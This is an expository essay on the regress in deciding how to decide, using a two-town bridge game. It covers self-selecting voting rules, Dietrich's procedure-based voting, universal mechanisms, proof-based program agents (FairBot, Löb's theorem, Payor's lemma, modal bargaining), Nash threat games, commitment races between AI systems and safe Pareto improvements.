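| Rule used to choose a rule | Plurality | Borda count | Anti-plurality | Winner |
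|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 4 | 3 | 3 | Plurality |
| Borda count (points) | 14 | 10 | 6 | Plurality |
| Anti-plurality (last places) | 0 | 3 | 7 | Plurality |

All three rules choose plurality, and plurality elects Ann. The group doesn't need to decide how to choose a rule, because every rule on its list leads to Ann. Suzuki and Horita call this regress convergence.

Requiring a rule to select itself can fail to end the regress if the three rules elect three different candidates. Everybody then ranks the rules in the same order as the candidates they elect, so the vote on rules repeats the vote on candidates. Each rule selects itself, at this level and every higher one, so the group still has no way to choose among the three.

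Such deadlocks seem to be rare in large groups. A project report hosted by Japan's National Institute of Informatics puts the chance of convergence at about 98% for these three rules and three candidates, assuming a very large society in which people care only about who wins. When voters are indifferent between rules, as Ann's supporters were between plurality and the Borda count, the figure includes any case where at least one way of ordering those rules leads to convergence.

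NII's publication list includes a 2023 paper with a bolder title, *A Society Can Always Decide How to Decide*. Any such guarantee has to deal with the deadlock that arises when three rules elect three different candidates and people care only about who wins. Further votes on the same list of rules will never resolve it, so the group needs something extra, such as another rule.

The 98% figure comes from large groups with varied preferences, where the rules together usually elect only one or two of the three candidates, so it doesn't carry over to the towns. If the towns can choose only between "agent 1 decides" and "agent 2 decides", they are deadlocked from the start.

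### Counting results instead of rules

People may have opinions about which procedures are right, regardless of who wins under them. In *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, Dietrich (2005) starts from the premise that a group's own judgments about procedures should determine how it decides. Each person names the procedure they consider right, and the group works out which option that procedure would select. This counts as the person's vote, and the option with the most votes wins.

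In Dietrich's example, 30 people have to elect one of four candidates. Ten think plurality voting is the right procedure, ten the Borda count, and ten the Hare system, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Given how the 30 people rank the candidates, candidate 1 would win under plurality and candidate 2 under the other two procedures. Candidate 2 therefore wins by 20 to 10, because 20 people favour a procedure that selects candidate 2.

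The result can differ from that of a vote on the procedures. Suppose 14 people favour plurality, 8 the Borda count and 8 the Hare system. If everybody voted for their preferred procedure, plurality would win and elect candidate 1. Dietrich's method still elects candidate 2, by 16 to 14, because most people favour a procedure that would elect that candidate.

Dietrich doubts that moving up a level would help a group like this. Possible procedures usually far outnumber candidates and are harder to compare, so people who can't agree on a procedure are unlikely to agree on how to choose one. Even if they did, the chosen procedure might win only narrowly, and most of the group could still think it was wrong.

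The method works only if the group agrees on which procedures people may name, and people name the ones they really believe in. Somebody who wants candidate 1 to win can claim to believe in plurality voting. Dietrich suggests collecting people's judgments once, before any particular decision comes up, when they have less reason to lie.

Dietrich also proves that this is the only method that satisfies certain axioms. These require, for example, that the result not depend on who submitted which procedure, and that the method itself not favour any option. As with bargaining solutions, the proof persuades only those who accept the axioms. The method is also little use with only two people. If the towns believe in procedures that lead to different sites, each site has one supporter and the result is a tie.

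### A game that contains its own amendments

One way to look for a self-selecting rule is to list rules and test each one. A different approach is to put all the possible negotiations into a single game. *Some Problems of Infinite Regress in Social-Choice Models* (Alameddine, 1990) explains how the economist Spyros Vassilakis built such a game, which Alameddine calls a universal mechanism. Its players can propose any change to the mechanism as a move within it.

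Alameddine is motivated by a difficulty in Gauthier's bargaining theory of justice. The theory requires fair bargaining, in which everyone is equally able to press their case. But fairness is itself a principle of justice, so the bargaining was supposed to produce it. Settling what counts as fair in an earlier round of bargaining would start the regress.

The underlying game in Alameddine's account is a Nash demand game. In a simple version, two agents divide one unit of a good, and each names the share it wants. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 1 is an equilibrium, whether the split is 50/50 or 90/10, so the agents have a reason to negotiate before they play.

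Vassilakis turns that negotiation into a game as well. Each agent makes two proposals at the same time. One is a mechanism for playing the demand game. The other is a mechanism for choosing among the agents' proposals. Since the agents may disagree about both, they can play a further game to coordinate their proposals, and another game before that. This produces an endless chain:

demand game ← first negotiation ← second negotiation ← third negotiation ← …

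Each arrow points from a negotiation to the game it is about. The universal mechanism is the limit of this chain. Roughly, a strategy in the limit is a complete plan that covers every level, with the levels fitting together. Adding one more level leaves the game essentially unchanged, just as putting one more item at the front of an endless list still leaves an endless list. This makes the limit a fixed point:

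strategies = demands + proposals about how to use these same strategies

Ordinary sets can't satisfy this equation if every possible proposal counts. Suppose there are ten strategies and a proposal assigns one of two results to each. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible proposals, far more than the ten strategies that were supposed to include them. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that infinite sets have the same problem.

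Vassilakis gets around this by limiting what counts as a proposal. The construction uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. Its strategies form domains, which computer scientists use to give precise meanings to programs, including programs that take other programs as input. Proposals must be continuous maps between domains, and there are few enough of these for the equation to have a solution. The universal mechanism therefore contains every proposal that can be expressed as such a map, but not every proposal anyone could imagine.

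Under these restrictions, the chain has a limit, which is a fixed point and is unique apart from relabelling. Alameddine notes that the equation may have other solutions, but this chain doesn't lead to them.

### What the universal mechanism leaves open

A complete game also needs an outcome function, which specifies the result of each combination of strategies. Alameddine leaves this function arbitrary and doesn't solve the demand game with its added levels of negotiation. Yet this function determines what happens when the agents' proposals conflict, which is the question that started the regress.

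In the towns' case, the result depends heavily on the outcome function. Suppose each town submits a complete plan, with agent 1's leading to site A and agent 2's to site B. One function would always follow agent 1's plan, another would always follow agent 2's, and a third would produce a bridge only if both plans led to the same site. Choosing either of the first two functions decides which town wins, while choosing the third returns the towns to the bridge game, with its three equilibria.

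Vassilakis proved that once somebody has fixed an outcome function, it extends to proposed revisions in exactly one consistent way. The towns therefore have to agree only on that function, instead of making a separate agreement for each of infinitely many levels. But they have as much reason to disagree about the function as about the site.

Self-stable voting rules have a similar limitation. The five members with ideals of 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 could keep rule 4 or rule 5 only if they were already using it. These rules give an exception to premise 4, because a rule already in force can settle whether to keep it, but they don't explain how the first rule came into force. Barbera and Jackson compare the problem to the chicken and the egg, since existing institutions shape the changes people can make and are the result of earlier changes.

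### Contracts that refer to contracts

An agreement can also refer directly to other agreements without a hierarchy of levels, as when a shop promises to match a competitor's price. If two shops each promise to charge whatever the other charges, a price of $5 satisfies both promises, and so does $50. If each instead promises to charge $1 less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both. Two contracts that refer to each other can therefore have many consistent readings or none.

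If each seller's contract can depend on its competitors' contracts, describing one contract means describing the others, which can lead to an infinite regress. In 1999 Larry Epstein and Michael Peters addressed this problem for economists who study competing sellers. They constructed a universal set of mechanisms in which a seller's terms can depend on the terms its competitors offer. Any narrower model of what sellers can offer fits inside this set, so economists can use it to check whether an equilibrium in a narrower model would still be an equilibrium if sellers could offer anything in the universal set.

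In 2012, Peters and Balázs Szentes took a more concrete approach, requiring each contract to be a text in a formal language and giving every text a code number. A contract can then refer to another by its number, even if that contract refers back to it, much as Tennenholtz's programs read each other's text. When everybody knows the payoffs, such contracts can support the same wide range of outcomes as Tennenholtz's programs, so the towns would still have to agree on which contracts to sign.

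## Programs that settle on a deal by proof

Like contracts, programs that refer to each other can have several consistent readings. Suppose two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate exactly when the other does. Mutual cooperation fits both rules, but so does mutual defection. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this ambiguity by comparing texts, but they defect against any program that isn't a copy. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids both problems by having each program act on what it can prove about the other.

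Their simplest program, FairBot, reads the other program's code and searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can describe programs and its own proofs because numbers can encode both. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

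Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this outcome is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so each seems to need the other to go first. Premise 3 of the regress argument creates the same difficulty, because it makes every agreement require an earlier one. The two FairBots can still prove that they will both cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

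### Löb's theorem

Write □P for the sentence "PA can prove P". Löb's theorem is:

If PA can prove □P → P, then PA can prove P.

The condition is hard to meet because PA usually can't prove □P → P, even though people who trust PA believe that whatever it proves is true. If P is "0 = 1", for example, □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove that claim only if it could also prove 0 = 1. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

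FairBots meet the condition because of how they work. Let P₁ be "program 1 cooperates" and P₂ be "program 2 cooperates". PA can establish each of these steps from the two programs' code:

1. Program 1 cooperates if there is a proof that program 2 does, so □P₂ → P₁.
2. Program 2 cooperates if there is a proof that program 1 does, so □P₁ → P₂.
3. A proof that both cooperate gives a proof that each does, so □(P₁ and P₂) → (□P₁ and □P₂).
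4. Together, these give □(P₁ and P₂) → (P₁ and P₂).

Löb's theorem now applies to the sentence "P₁ and P₂", so PA can prove that both programs cooperate. Each program therefore finds the proof it is looking for. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. Neither program has to wait for the other to act, because the proof exists before either one runs.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, if those systems have enough in common for the argument to work.

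FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with a program that always cooperates.

PrudentBot's extra test needs a stronger system than PA. Proving that FairBot defects against a program that always defects requires proving that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation fails. PA can't prove that any search in PA fails, because if PA were inconsistent it would prove everything. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Programs that bargain use the whole series.

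### Programs that stop searching

FairBot may have to search forever, which a real program can't do. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check only proofs up to some length k, and showed that such programs cooperate if k is large enough. The proof that they cooperate is about a search through all proofs up to length k, including itself, but it can fit within the limit because it only has to mention the search, without carrying it out. A limit of a million symbols takes seven digits to write, so the limit can grow much faster than the proof.

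Nobody has a good estimate of how large k must be. Levine lists this as an open problem and says that an explicit bound would turn Löb's argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Before a program finds a proof, it also has no partial confidence to act on. Levine suggests that it could use logical induction, which assigns something like probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

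Duclaux and colleagues have put the theory of limited searches into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They also settled an open problem about two programs with opposite defaults, DupocBot and CupodBot. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a FairBot with a limited search. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The argument uses the symmetry between the two actions. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and swapping them in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, so the two programs must take opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects.

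Two DupocBots with large enough limits both cooperate, so by the same symmetry, two CupodBots with the same limits both defect. This is odd because CupodBot sounds friendlier, since it needs a proof before defecting, while DupocBot needs one before cooperating. But each CupodBot finds a proof that the other will defect.

All these results require each program to read the code that the other will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues prove that transparency achieves nothing if both players can undetectably change how their programs behave. If nobody randomises, the programs can then sustain only the equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

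### Payor's shorter route

The usual proof of Löb's theorem constructs an extra sentence that refers to its own provability. James Payor found a lemma that doesn't need one. Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". Payor's lemma is:

If PA can prove □(□x → x) → x, then PA can prove x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy, meaning that it will cooperate if it verifies that it will. The lemma's condition is then that the group cooperates once it has verified its own trustworthiness. The whole proof takes six steps:

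| Step | Formula | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. | True by logic alone |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If the group verifies that it will cooperate, it verifies that it is trustworthy. | Follows from step 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | If the group verifies that it is trustworthy, it cooperates. | Assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | The group is trustworthy. | Steps 2 and 3 |
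| 5 | □(□x → x) | The group verifies that it is trustworthy. | Follows from step 4 |
| 6 | x | The group cooperates. | Steps 3 and 5 |

To use the lemma, each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy, whereas FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the others will cooperate. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies this to three agents, and estimates that the argument takes about 6 lines of logic instead of the 18 needed to prove Löb's theorem first. The lemma also relies on fewer assumptions about provability, so it holds in some logics where Löb's theorem fails.

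*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) describes Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma as ways of getting from trust to belief. Under Löb's theorem, a group that trusts its belief that it will cooperate already has that belief. Payor's lemma instead requires a proof that this trust would lead the group to cooperate.

### Which deal to prove

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious deal for programs to look for, but the bridge game has at least two. Programs that look for different deals find no proof, just as Tennenholtz's programs fail to match when their authors favour different sites.

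Agent 1 could submit a more flexible program that looks for a deal at A first and accepts B if that fails. But agent 2's best response to that program is to accept only B. Löb's theorem lets programs carry out a deal without an earlier agreement, but it doesn't determine which deal they should look for.

The programs need a way to deal with partners whose ideas of fairness differ, without rewarding partners for asking for more. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes one. In its example, two agents play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One agent offers only a deal that gives itself 14 and the other 9. The other would gain 1 by accepting, but Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, because an agent known to accept such offers would never get a better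 one.

Suppose the partner sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. Accepting that deal would also reward the partner for its opinion. But the agent could safely accept (10, 11), because the partner would get less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing to equal shares. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair deal only if "both sides are doing worse than what you consider to be a fair bargain".

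The simplest version of the rule comes from a reply to Yudkowsky. Each agent accepts any deal that gives the other side no more than the agent considers fair, and the two then take the best deal that both accept. Suppose agent 1 considers A fair and so accepts deals that give agent 2 at most 2, while agent 2 considers B fair and so accepts deals that give agent 1 at most 2. The best deal that both accept then gives each agent 2.

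An agent can't gain by exaggerating, because its payoff depends only on what the other agent considers fair. The bridge game shows this if each town can say that either a fair coin toss or its own site is fair:

| | Agent 2 says the coin toss is fair | Agent 2 says B is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 says the coin toss is fair** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2.5 |
| **Agent 1 says A is fair** | 2.5, 2 | 2, 2 |

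Agent 1 gets the same payoff in both rows. If it exaggerates, it only hurts agent 2.

The point (2, 2) is also the Pareto meet minimum. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe renegotiation programs that guarantee a floor of this kind. With more than two agents, Yudkowsky's rule gives each agent the lowest payoff that any other agent considers fair for it.

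### Making exaggeration costly

An agent doesn't lose anything by exaggerating under the simplest rule either, and several people who replied to Yudkowsky saw this as a flaw. An agent with even a slight wish to hurt its partner could do so without losing anything itself. It could also threaten to make a more extreme claim to get its partner to concede more.

Yudkowsky's own version avoids this by having each agent allow the other side less the further a deal falls below what the agent considers its own fair payoff. Suppose an agent insists that the other side lose at least 0.1 for every unit that the agent loses compared with its fair deal. If agent 2 considers the coin toss fair and agent 1 claims A, the result is (2.44, 1.94) instead of (2.5, 2), so agent 1 now loses 0.06 by exaggerating.

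This penalty also applies to agents who disagree sincerely. If each town believes its own site is fair, each gets 1.89 instead of 2. According to one reply, the penalty should therefore be close to zero when agents can read each other's code reliably, and larger when they have less reason to trust what they read.

Yudkowsky pointed out that some partners may be pushovers, which is a reason for a larger penalty. Suppose some of agent 1's potential partners would accept A as fair and the rest insist on the coin toss. By claiming A, agent 1 gets 3 from a pushover, which is 0.5 more than if it had settled for the coin toss, but it loses 0.06 with everybody else. Without a larger penalty, agent 1 does better on average by exaggerating if more than about one partner in ten is a pushover.

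### A search through a list of deals

In 2015 Patrick LaVictoire, one of Barasz's co-authors, turned the simplest version of the rule into an algorithm. The resulting programs are called modal bargaining agents, after the modal logic of provability. They work like this:

1. **Make a grid.** Take the payoffs that each agent can get from efficient outcomes without a lottery, add the fallback, and keep the feasible combinations. In the bridge game these are (3, 2), (2, 3), (2, 2) and the fallback (0, 0).
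2. **Put the points in a shared order.** Points that are more grid lines away from the fallback come first. The deals at A and B are each three lines away, and (2, 2) is two lines away.
3. **Skip unfair points.** Each program ignores any deal that gives the other agent more than its own agent considers fair.
4. **Search for a proof.** At the nth point, each program searches in PA+n for a proof that the other will play its part in that deal. If it finds one, it plays its own part. Otherwise it goes on to the next point, and if it reaches the end of the list it plays the fallback.

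LaVictoire assumes that the original game has only one equilibrium to fall back on. The bridge game has three, so suppose instead that towns without a deal build nothing. Suppose also that they share a source of random numbers, which lets them carry out (2, 2) as a lottery. If each town considers its own site fair, the search goes as follows:

| Deal | System | Agent 1's program | Agent 2's program | Result |
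|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | PA+1 | Searches | Skips | No proof |
| (2, 3) | PA+2 | Skips | Searches | No proof |
| (2, 2) | PA+3 | Searches | Searches | Both find a proof |

When they reach (2, 2), the programs are in the same position as two FairBots, and the proof follows from Löb's theorem. They need a stronger proof system at each new point because they have to prove that the earlier searches failed. PA+3 can prove this about searches in PA+1 and PA+2, but not about searches in PA+3.

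### Who orders the list?

The programs have to use the same list. Suppose agent 2's programmer also puts the coin toss on the grid, which adds 2.5 to each agent's possible payoffs. Agent 2's list now has six deals before the fallback, and (2, 2) comes last. Agent 1's program looks for (2, 2) in PA+3, while agent 2's looks for it in PA+6, after another search in PA+4 or PA+5. Agent 1's program would have to prove that this earlier search fails, but PA+3 is too weak to prove it. The towns get no bridge, although both would have accepted (2, 2).

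So far this is pure coordination, since neither town cares which grid they use. A conflict arises if both agents accept more than one of the best deals. Suppose each town considers the other's site fair. Both then accept every deal on the grid, and the bridge goes to whichever site comes first on the list. The ordering rule doesn't determine which site that is, because the deals at A and B are equally far from the fallback. Agent 1 gains if A comes first and agent 2 gains if B does, so the towns are playing the bridge game again.

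*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) has the same gap in a more general setting. It allows any number of players, and each has a set of outcomes it accepts as not exploiting it. If these sets satisfy a continuity condition, at least one outcome belongs to all of them. The players then choose a mutually acceptable outcome such that no other would be better for everyone. If several qualify, the procedure picks one arbitrarily.

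One way to avoid having several best deals is to make the agents stricter. In the discussion of LaVictoire's algorithm, somebody suggested that an agent should accept a deal only if neither side gets more than in the agent's fair deal. This always leaves a single best deal, but it can be a poor one. Two modest towns would end up with (2, 2) and lose the bridge a fifth of the time, only because they are modest. Somebody else gave a worse example, in which two people dividing a dollar each offer all of it to the other and the rule has them burn it.

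### Attempts to avoid a shared order

Participants in the same discussion suggested several other repairs, including an earlier stage in which the programs look for an order they can share. Each program draws an order at random from its own collection of natural-seeming orders and tries to prove, in PA+1, that both programs will use it. If that fails, it draws again and tries in PA+2, and so on. Once the programs agree on an order, they use it to search for a deal.

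If the collections overlap, the programs will almost certainly agree eventually, but it can take a long time. With ten orders each and only one in common, they have a 1% chance of agreeing at each attempt and a 37% chance of still not having agreed after 100 attempts. If the collections don't overlap, the programs never agree. Each programmer also has a reason to include only orders that favour their own side, so the extra stage doesn't remove the conflict.

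Picking an order at random together wouldn't avoid the problem, because the programs would first have to agree on how to read the dice.

LaVictoire later suggested letting each program draw deals at random from those it accepts, with a bias towards its own interest. The chance of drawing a deal is proportional to

e^(K × the agent's own payoff)

where K measures how strong the bias is. The programs agree the first time they both draw the same deal at the same level. If each town insists that its own site is fair, the only deal they can agree on is (2, 2), apart from the fallback. Leaving the fallback out of the draw, each program picks (2, 2) 27% of the time when K is 1, and they match after about 14 draws on average. When K is 3, it takes about 445.

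This removes the shared order, but the towns now have a reason to disagree about K. Suppose both are modest and accept all three deals. If they use the same K, they are equally likely to end up at A or B. If agent 1 uses K = 1 and agent 2 uses K = 3, they end up at B 84% of the time. Each town therefore gains from having the stronger bias, and as both increase their bias, they take longer to agree.

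The most promising suggestion replaces the grid with a descending list of values, shared by both programs, for the product of the two agents' gains over the fallback. For each value, each program works out which payoffs with that product it would consider fair. In the bridge game the list could be 6, 4 and 0. At 6, agent 1 proposes (3, 2) and agent 2 proposes (2, 3), so the search fails. At 4, both propose (2, 2) and both find a proof.

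The programs only have to use the same largest product and the same number of evenly spaced steps. Neither number favors one agent over the other, and if the steps are small, the choice of numbers hardly affects the outcome when each town asks for more than the other considers fair. For such towns, the conflict over the order becomes a pure coordination problem.

When agents ask for less than they could jointly get, an earlier phase of the method scales up their requests proportionally until they reach the Pareto frontier. Two towns that ask for 2 each end up with 2.5 each. But an agent can still gain by asking for more when its partner asks for little. If one town knows that the other will ask for only 2, it can ask for 3 and get it.

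### Is prior coordination harmful?

LaVictoire wanted the programs to need as little prior coordination as possible. Another participant asked what harm prior coordination did, since the programs already had to share a protocol, a list of products and a source of random numbers. If they could also exchange their views of fairness beforehand, the algorithm would be very simple. Each program would find the deal with the largest product among those everyone considered fair, and play its part if it could prove that the result would be fair by its own standard.

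LaVictoire replied that the aim was for programs to find everything they needed in their environment and then reason about each other, as FairBots in different programming languages do. A natural order of deals or a natural list of products might stand out to both programs, like noon at Grand Central Station. But what each agent considers fair is a fact about that agent, so the programs couldn't work it out from their surroundings. Describing it in full might also require them to exchange an infinite amount of information.

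How much the agents must coordinate beforehand matters less for the regress than whether they have a reason to disagree about it. Two towns could settle the number of steps in a list of products with a single message, but agreeing on which site comes first is harder, even though it takes only one bit of information. Exchanging views about fairness is harmless under Yudkowsky's rule if the towns report them honestly, but a town that knows its partner's views in advance can adjust its own claim to exploit modest ones.

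### Games where proofs are not enough

Some games have no good equilibrium for programs of this kind, whatever list they use. One is matching pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and otherwise player 2 wins. For any finite collection of proof-based programs one player might submit, the other player has a program that beats them all. It searches further than they do, predicts their choices and counters them.

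This game has no equilibrium even if the players pick their programs at random, because each player could get its chance of winning as close to 100% as it liked. An equilibrium does exist if the programs can randomise their own moves, since both can then play heads half the time.

Randomising doesn't help when players can form coalitions. Suppose three people divide ten coins, and any two who propose the same division can impose it. Whatever they do, some pair could do better by agreeing to take the third person's share. The same is true of programs that read each other.

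A version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a large reward for defection is closer to the towns' problem. Each player gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. Their combined payoff is highest when one exploits the other, and they can let chance decide who does. Each player randomly submits one of two programs, designed so that player 1 gets the 10 in two of the four pairings and player 2 gets it in the other two. Each player therefore expects 5. As in a jointly controlled lottery, neither can bias the result alone through its choice of program.

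But either player could do better by submitting a program that always defects. Some equilibria prevent this and still give each player 5, but they require each player to choose from an infinite series of increasingly complex programs. Each program in the series also tests whether the simpler ones could exploit its opponent. If there is any limit on the programs' complexity, no equilibrium is efficient, even if the programs can randomise. Even two players who had already agreed on an equal split could not enforce it with such limited programs.

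## What happens when negotiation fails

When LaVictoire's programs reach the end of their list without proving a deal, they play the fallback. Neither program has to accept the fallback beforehand, or a procedure that leads to it. Similarly, the towns could argue for a year about the site, how to choose it, and how to choose a way of choosing it. At the end, each town still builds a road somewhere or builds nothing, and each gets the resulting payoff.

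This makes the fallback an exception to premise 2 of the regress argument, that a procedure settles a disagreement only if all the parties accept it. It also lets each town compare a proposal with what it expects if the talks fail, however many levels of procedure they are arguing about. For example, when agent 2 had the last word, it accepted site A because its payoff there was 2, more than the 1.2 it expected from the mixed equilibrium.

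The fallback doesn't determine which deal the towns choose, though, because both prefer every point on the frontier to (0, 0). They can agree completely about what failure would bring and still disagree about the site.

### Why the fallback affects the deal

Along the frontier of the bridge game the payoffs sum to 5, and Nash's solution gives agent 1

x₁ = (5 + d₁ − d₂) / 2

as long as the result is between 2 and 3. Only the difference between the fallback payoffs matters. Fallbacks of (0, 0) and (1.2, 1.2) both lead to (2.5, 2.5), so the towns needn't settle which of these would follow a breakdown. With the quarry, the fallback is (1, 0) and the solution is (3, 2).

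A fallback of (0, −1) also leads to (3, 2). Agent 1 therefore gains as much from making failure worse for agent 2 as from making it better for itself. A town that sees this may look for ways to harm the other.

### Choosing threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the players choose the fallback themselves. The game has three steps:

1. Each player chooses a threat, which is what it will do if they fail to agree.
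2. The players tell each other their threats.
3. They play a demand game like the one in Alameddine's account, except that both carry out their threats if their demands are incompatible.

Nash assumes that something compels the players to carry out their threats, because they usually wouldn't want to. The demand game again has many equilibria, and Nash selects one by assuming that the players are slightly unsure which deals are feasible. As this uncertainty shrinks, the result approaches the Nash solution, where the fallback is the outcome of carrying out the threats.

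Suppose agent 1 runs a ferry that agent 2 depends on. Closing it would lower agent 1's payoff by 0.2 and agent 2's by 1. If agent 1 threatens to close it, the fallback moves from (0, 0) to (−0.2, −1) and the deal moves from (2.5, 2.5) to (2.9, 2.1). Agent 2 might reply by threatening to close a road, which would lower its own payoff by 0.3 and agent 1's by 0.8. The fallback is then (−1, −1.3) and the deal is (2.65, 2.35). Each threat is worth making because it would hurt the other agent more than the agent making it.

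*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) applies Nash's solution to a threatener who demands a ransom R. Let T be the harm to the target, C the cost to the threatener of carrying out the threat, and α a number from 0 to 1 for how credible the threat is. The fallback is then (−αT, −αC), with the target's payoff first. The Nash solution maximises

(αT − R) × (αC + R)

which gives

R = α(T − C) / 2

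With the ferry, T is 1, C is 0.2 and the threat is fully credible, so R is 0.4, the amount agent 1 gained by making the threat.

In Nash's theory, the players always reach a deal, so they never carry out their threats. Real talks sometimes fail, and threats make failure worse. If the towns' talks failed one time in five, agent 1 would average 1.92 with both threats in place and 2 with none. Agent 2 would average 1.62 with both threats and would also do better with none.

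### Two systems that each lock in 60%

Nash's players choose their threats at the same time and learn each other's threats before making demands. Agents who can commit whenever they like may not learn about each other's commitments in time. DiGiovanni gives a hypothetical example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. In the example, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in 60% before either sees the other's demand.

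A simple model shows how likely this is. Suppose the systems split the resource equally if neither commits, and a system that hasn't committed accepts the remaining 40% if the other has. If both commit, they get nothing. Let p be the probability that each commits. The systems randomise only if committing and waiting are equally good:

60(1 − p) = 40p + 50(1 − p)

This gives p = 20%, so both commit 4% of the time. If they could lock in 80% instead, each would commit 60% of the time and they would clash 36% of the time. Each would then expect 32% of the resource, compared with 50% if neither committed. These figures assume that each system correctly estimates how likely the other is to commit. If each estimated that it was certain to be faster, they would clash every time.

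In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that agents who care about consequences have a reason to commit early, even before thinking carefully about what to commit to. An agent that waits may learn that its rival has already committed, and then its best response is to give way. So agents may rush into commitments they would have rejected after more thought.

DiGiovanni doubts that the obvious remedy, making commitments conditional, is enough. A system that could commit to "demand 60% unless the other side has already made an incompatible demand" might expect a rival who saw the condition to exploit it by demanding more, and so prefer an unconditional commitment.

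Another proposal is to accept greedy demands just rarely enough to make them unprofitable. A system that considers an equal split fair could accept a demand for 60% with a probability slightly below 5/6, and a demand for 80% with a probability slightly below 5/8. The rival's expected share is a little less than 50% in both cases. A rival that knew this would ask for half, and one that asked for more anyway would still get a deal most of the time. The weakness is that the rival may have already committed to a demand after guessing wrongly how the system would respond.

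Some people also argue that a suitable decision theory would make commitments unnecessary. Under updateless decision theory, for example, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation, so learning of a rival's commitment needn't make it give way. DiGiovanni sets that question aside and treats the resolution to follow such a theory as a commitment. If so, two agents could still adopt policies that clash.

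### Making failure less costly

Both systems in the 60% case could gain without giving up their demands if they changed what happens when the demands clash. For example, they could honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as an imperfect historical precedent.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents play that leaves none of them worse off, no matter how they would have played by default. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea grew out of unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published a blog post on an early version in 2017. Oesterheld and Conitzer later formalized it.

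In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves its decision to an expert commission. Each commission chooses whether to raise an army or send only the country's leader, and whether to demand the desert or refrain. In each payoff pair, Country 1's payoff comes first.

| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | Leader, demand | Leader, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
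| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Leader, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Leader, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country does worse without an army whatever the other country does, so each commission raises one. They then play the game in the top left corner. If both demand the desert, they fight a war, and each gets a payoff of −3.

The countries can avoid war by giving their commissions two instructions. The commissions must send only leaders, and they must treat a clash between two leaders as though it were worth −3 to each country:

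| What the commissions play for | Leader 2 demands | Leader 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader 1 demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Leader 1 refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These numbers match the top left corner of the full game, so the commissions have the same reasons as before to demand the desert or refrain. But when both leaders demand it, the countries actually get 1 each. Every other outcome gives them what they would have got with armies.

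Each country's instruction has to depend on the other giving the same one. Otherwise a country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5. Such instructions can form an equilibrium in a program game because each program can check the other's text before it complies.

### Assumptions and results

Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose that the countries can't or won't put probabilities on what their commissions will do, which may be why they delegated in the first place. An improvement must therefore be certain to leave neither country worse off, however likely war is. If the countries did have probabilities, they could calculate what each expected from the default and agree on a lottery that gave both more. In the symmetric equilibrium, for instance, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time and each country expects 0.75.

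The argument relies on two assumptions about the commissions:

- They never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

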